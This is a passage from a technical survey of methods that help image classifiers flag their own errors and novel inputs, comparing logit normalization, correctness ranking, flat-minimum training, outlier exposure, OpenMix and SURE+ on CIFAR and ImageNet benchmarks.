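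They found that outlier exposure lowers the network's confidence in its correct predictions and packs the features of each class more tightly. A lion misclassified as a tiger then lies closer to the correctly classified tigers. They expect tight packing to help flag novel inputs, which usually lie further away.

*AOE* (2026) smooths the network's own output on each outlier and uses the result as the training target, instead of equal probabilities. According to the paper, pushing every outlier all the way to equal probabilities narrows the gap between familiar and novel inputs more than necessary.

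Logit normalization needs no outliers. Ordinary training keeps rewarding larger logits even when the network already classifies an image correctly. Doubling the clear lion's logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, found that the logits for novel inputs grow during training too. They therefore compute the loss from

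v / (τ · ‖v‖)

where ‖v‖ is the length of the logit vector v and τ is a constant, 0.04 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Both sets of logits for the lion now give the same loss, so the network can reduce it only by changing the proportions between them. After training, the system computes softmax confidence from the original logits as usual.

For a CIFAR-10 network, logit normalization reduced the average share of novel images accepted from 49.5% to 15.7%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. However, it made errors harder to detect in the *OpenMix* comparison, where a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 79.6% for errors with logit normalization and 84.9% with plain training. Its accuracy was also 1.6 points lower with logit normalization.

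*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* proposes normalizing the logits after training instead, with settings tuned for selective classification. The normalization cannot change the predicted class.

### Training against errors

The correctness ranking loss uses the training history as a rough guide to how hard each image is. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, recorded how often the network classified each training image correctly as training went on. For a pair of images, they subtract the less successful image's values from the other's and add this loss to the usual one:

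loss = max(0, difference in success rate − difference in confidence)

Suppose the network has classified a clear image of a lion correctly 95% of the time and an image of a half-hidden lion correctly 55% of the time. If its confidences are 0.98 and 0.80, the loss is the gap in accuracy minus the gap in confidence, or 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22. Training then widens the gap in confidence, mostly by lowering the confidence for the half-hidden lion. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-110, the method reduced AURC from 0.087 to 0.074 and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 74.2%.

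FMFP looks for a flat minimum, a setting of the network's weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) starts the procedure from a partly trained network, at epoch 120 in its CIFAR experiments. Each update moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The method also averages the network's weights over the rest of training.

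Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain why flat minima should help a network flag its errors. If small changes to the weights don't turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, the network has a large margin on that input. They expect flat minima to preserve confidence in such predictions while lowering it for misclassified inputs. They also found that a network's confidence can overfit, so that the network gets worse at ranking errors below correct predictions as training continues.

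### Whether the two aims conflict

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *RCL*, tested whether one network could learn to detect both errors and novel inputs. The table gives their results for a ResNet-110. AURC measures error detection on familiar images only (lower is better), and AUROC measures novelty detection.

| Training | CIFAR-10: AURC | CIFAR-10: novelty AUROC | CIFAR-100: AURC | CIFAR-100: novelty AUROC |
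|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0090 | 89.9% | 0.090 | 73.3% |
| Logit normalization | 0.0141 | 94.2% | 0.122 | 82.2% |
| Correctness ranking | 0.0066 | 91.1% | 0.077 | 72.0% |
| FMFP | 0.0053 | 94.1% | 0.068 | 72.9% |
| Correctness ranking and logit normalization | 0.0085 | 91.9% | 0.080 | 74.0% |
| FMFP and logit normalization | 0.0133 | 91.4% | 0.127 | 84.1% |

On CIFAR-10, adding logit normalization to FMFP made the network worse at flagging both errors and novel inputs. AURC rose from 0.0053 to 0.0133, well above the value for plain training, and the novelty AUROC fell from 94.1% to 91.4%. FMFP alone matched logit normalization alone on novel inputs and was far better on errors. The two training procedures probably interfere with each other.

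On CIFAR-100 there was a real exchange. Adding logit normalization to FMFP raised the novelty AUROC by 11 points but nearly doubled AURC.

The result for correctness ranking is less clear. Zhu and colleagues write that adding logit normalization to correctness ranking made error detection worse than plain training, but their table shows better results than plain training on both tasks and both data sets. A separate graph of results at different normalization strengths does show worse error detection.

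They trace the conflict to the order of the average confidences. After plain training on CIFAR-100, correct predictions had the highest average confidence, followed by novel images and then errors. Correctness ranking and FMFP kept this order, while logit normalization and outlier exposure put novel images below errors. Training harms SCOD when it brings the confidence of either group closer to that of correct predictions, but the order of the two groups doesn't matter by itself.

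The novelty AUROC obscures this because it treats errors as inputs to accept. Moon and colleagues point out that this puts their method at a disadvantage, because the method is designed to lower confidence on errors. The joint tests in *RCL* can be used to remove this effect. On CIFAR, they contain equal numbers of errors and novel images, so the joint AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups.

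The CIFAR-100 results imply an AUROC for separating correct predictions from novel images of 82.4% with plain training, 81.4% with correctness ranking, 81.5% with FMFP and 88.0% with logit normalization. Some tension therefore remains between detecting errors and detecting novel images, although correctness ranking and FMFP, which train against errors, lower this AUROC by only about a point. On CIFAR-10, FMFP raises it from 91.7% to 95.9%.

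The size of the network matters too. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, FMFP lowered AURC from 0.046 to 0.037 and raised the novelty AUROC from 77.5% to 79.9%. Flagging errors can conflict with flagging novel inputs, but these results don't show that it must.

### Learning one aim after the other

Zhu and colleagues found that a network did better when it learned the two aims in sequence. Their first version switched from correctness ranking to logit normalization partway through training. This improved both tasks over plain training, but the best time to switch was hard to know in advance. They then developed reliable continual learning, which has three steps:

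1. Train the network with correctness ranking or FMFP.
2. Fine-tune it for ten epochs with logit normalization, adding a penalty for changing weights that were important after step 1.
3. Average the weights of the starting network and of the ten networks saved after each epoch.

The penalty in step 2 comes from earlier work on stopping networks from forgetting old tasks:

w · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

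Here θ_i* is a weight's value after step 1, θ_i is its current value, and F_i estimates how sensitive the network's output is to that weight. The penalty for changing a weight by a given amount is proportional to F_i, so fine-tuning mainly changes the weights that matter less to the first aim.

On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-110, the joint AUROC was 83.6% after plain training, 84.2% after correctness ranking and 87.7% after all three steps. Accuracy rose by only one point over plain training, so most of the gain came from better ranking. Training for the aims in the opposite order gave a joint AUROC of 85.6%.

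There is still a tradeoff between detecting errors and detecting novel inputs. Fine-tuning without the penalty or the averaging gave AUROCs of 84.5% for errors and 84.0% for novelty. Adding both raised the AUROC for errors to 86.1% but lowered it for novelty to 81.0%. Both error AUROCs are much higher than the 73.2% from training with FMFP and logit normalization together.

The evidence on larger images is weaker. With a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes, reliable continual learning raised the joint AUROC from 91.7% to 92.6%, but logit normalization alone reached 94.1%. Zhu and colleagues say this test also contained equal numbers of errors and novel images. That can't be right, because logit normalization had an AUROC of 86.9% for errors and would have needed 101% for novel images to reach 94.1% jointly. The test probably contained more novel images than errors, which favours logit normalization.

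They also fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on a large ImageNet collection. Logit normalization did not improve its novelty detection, so they used FMFP and outlier exposure instead. The joint AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose only from 92.7% to 93.1%, but 92.7% was already higher than any of their convolutional networks reached.

### Using outliers to detect errors

For the joint task, Cen and colleagues compared outlier exposure with pretraining, again using a CIFAR-100 network and novel images from TinyImageNet. Outlier exposure raised the joint AUROC from 84.9% to 88.8%. Starting from pretrained weights raised it to 90.5%, and doing both raised it to 92.5%.

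Almost all the outlier-based methods that Cen and colleagues tested separated correct predictions from novel inputs better than plain training did, but separated correct predictions from errors less well. Pretraining improved both separations. They suggest that a pretrained network may have seen more images of the known classes, while outliers add no information about those classes. The pretrained network may also have seen the novel classes, since TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

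They also tried using outliers without retraining the network, by giving the system five reference images of each novel class. A score that compared each input with these images and the training images had a joint AUROC of 95.1%, but its AUROC for errors was only 79.6%, compared with 89.6% for softmax confidence. They then added this score to softmax uncertainty, with a weight that stayed small unless the input looked clearly novel. This raised the AUROC for errors to 88.0% and the joint AUROC to 95.5%. This method requires examples of the novel classes that will appear later, which a designer often won't have.

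In their 2025 critique of novelty scores, Li and colleagues object that a network trained with outlier exposure can still assign inputs only to the known classes. *OpenMix* adds a class for outliers during training and blends each outlier with a training image. An image that is 60% lion (a known class) and 40% car (an outlier) gets the label 0.6 lion and 0.4 outlier. These blends resemble the uncertain inputs near a class better than whole outliers do. After training, the system drops the extra class and uses softmax confidence over the original ones.

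Both changes are necessary. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, plain training gave an AURC of 0.0095. Adding only the extra class barely changed this, and blending with equal class probabilities as the outlier's label worsened it to 0.0124. The full method improved it to 0.0063. It raised the average novelty AUROC from 89.9% to 93.2%, compared with 98.0% for outlier exposure and 93.8% for FMFP, which uses no outliers. *OpenMix* also detected errors better than plain training when the outliers were random noise, so part of its benefit probably doesn't depend on what real outliers look like.

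### What SURE+ adds

Li and colleagues' 2026 paper on joint reliability assessment starts from SURE, an earlier training recipe for detecting errors. SURE combines RegMixup (which trains on blended images alongside the originals), flat-minimum training, weight averaging, correctness ranking and a classifier based on the angles between features. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, SURE was more accurate than plain training, but its DS-AURC was worse when the novel images were far from the training data (0.393 against 0.368).

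Their new recipe, SURE+, drops correctness ranking and the angle-based classifier, which they found added complexity for little benefit. It keeps RegMixup and adds RegPixMix, which trains the network to cope with stronger changes to the pixels. It also uses a more stable form of flat-minimum training and a running average of the weights that counts recent ones more heavily. Averaging the weights changes the size of the signals inside the network, so SURE+ recalculates its normalization statistics.

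With softmax confidence, DS-AURC fell from 0.202 after plain training to 0.173 for near novel images, and from 0.368 to 0.314 for far ones. The drop for far images came entirely from adding RegPixMix as the last step, since the earlier changes had not improved on plain training there. Combining better training with a second score can reduce DS-AURC further. With nearest-neighbour distance as the second score, SURE+ reached 0.253 on far images, compared with 0.335 for plain training with the same two scores.

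### Better classification or better rejection

SURE+ also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, which left fewer errors to reject. With a perfect rejection rule, this increase would lower DS-AURC from 0.028 to 0.018. That drop of 0.010 is about a third of the improvement with near novel images and a fifth with far ones.

This calculation probably understates the role of accuracy, because more accurate classifiers often also rank their predictions better. Cen and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from 59.4% to 73.3% with data augmentation and longer training. The AUROC rose from 82.5% to 85.7% for separating correct predictions from errors, and from 81.7% to 84.7% for separating correct predictions from novel images.

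Equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how well they reject. While building SURE+, Li and colleagues changed only the method of weight averaging. Accuracy stayed at about 80.6%, but DS-AURC with far novel images worsened from 0.352 to 0.420. Recalculating the normalization statistics brought it back down to 0.356. The difference between these networks was larger than the whole gain from SURE+.

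For errors on familiar images, the AUGRC formula can also separate the effect of higher accuracy from that of better ranking. FMFP lowered AUGRC on CIFAR-10 from 0.0068 to 0.0047 with the ResNet-110, mostly by improving the ranking, since its small gain in accuracy explains less than a tenth of the drop. *OpenMix* lowered AUGRC on CIFAR-100 from 0.065 to 0.055, mostly by making the classifier more accurate. The rise in accuracy from 73.3% to 75.8% would have produced about four fifths of that drop without any improvement in ranking.

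In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) reports that adding a loss to pull each class's features towards their centre made a CIFAR-10 classifier more accurate but lowered its average novelty AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This is a counterexample to the belief that higher accuracy leads to better novelty detection, which *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a comparison of 56 training recipes, describes as widely held. The result also counts against the idea that tightly packed classes always help to detect novel inputs.

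Some methods improve novelty detection but reduce accuracy, and evaluations of the joint task must include the extra errors. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines outlier exposure with a learned average of network weights. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 69.9% with the learned average. The paper's correction raised accuracy to 72.7% and the energy score's AUROC against house numbers from 85.4% to 90.1%. The corrected network still makes about 125 more errors per 10,000 familiar images than the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

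A network that stays accurate on familiar images can still lose accuracy on others. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that outlier exposure reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. *BootOOD* (2025) creates artificial novel features from the training images instead of using real outliers. It argues that a collection of outliers may not resemble novel inputs that are similar to the training images, and that making the classifier handle many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy.
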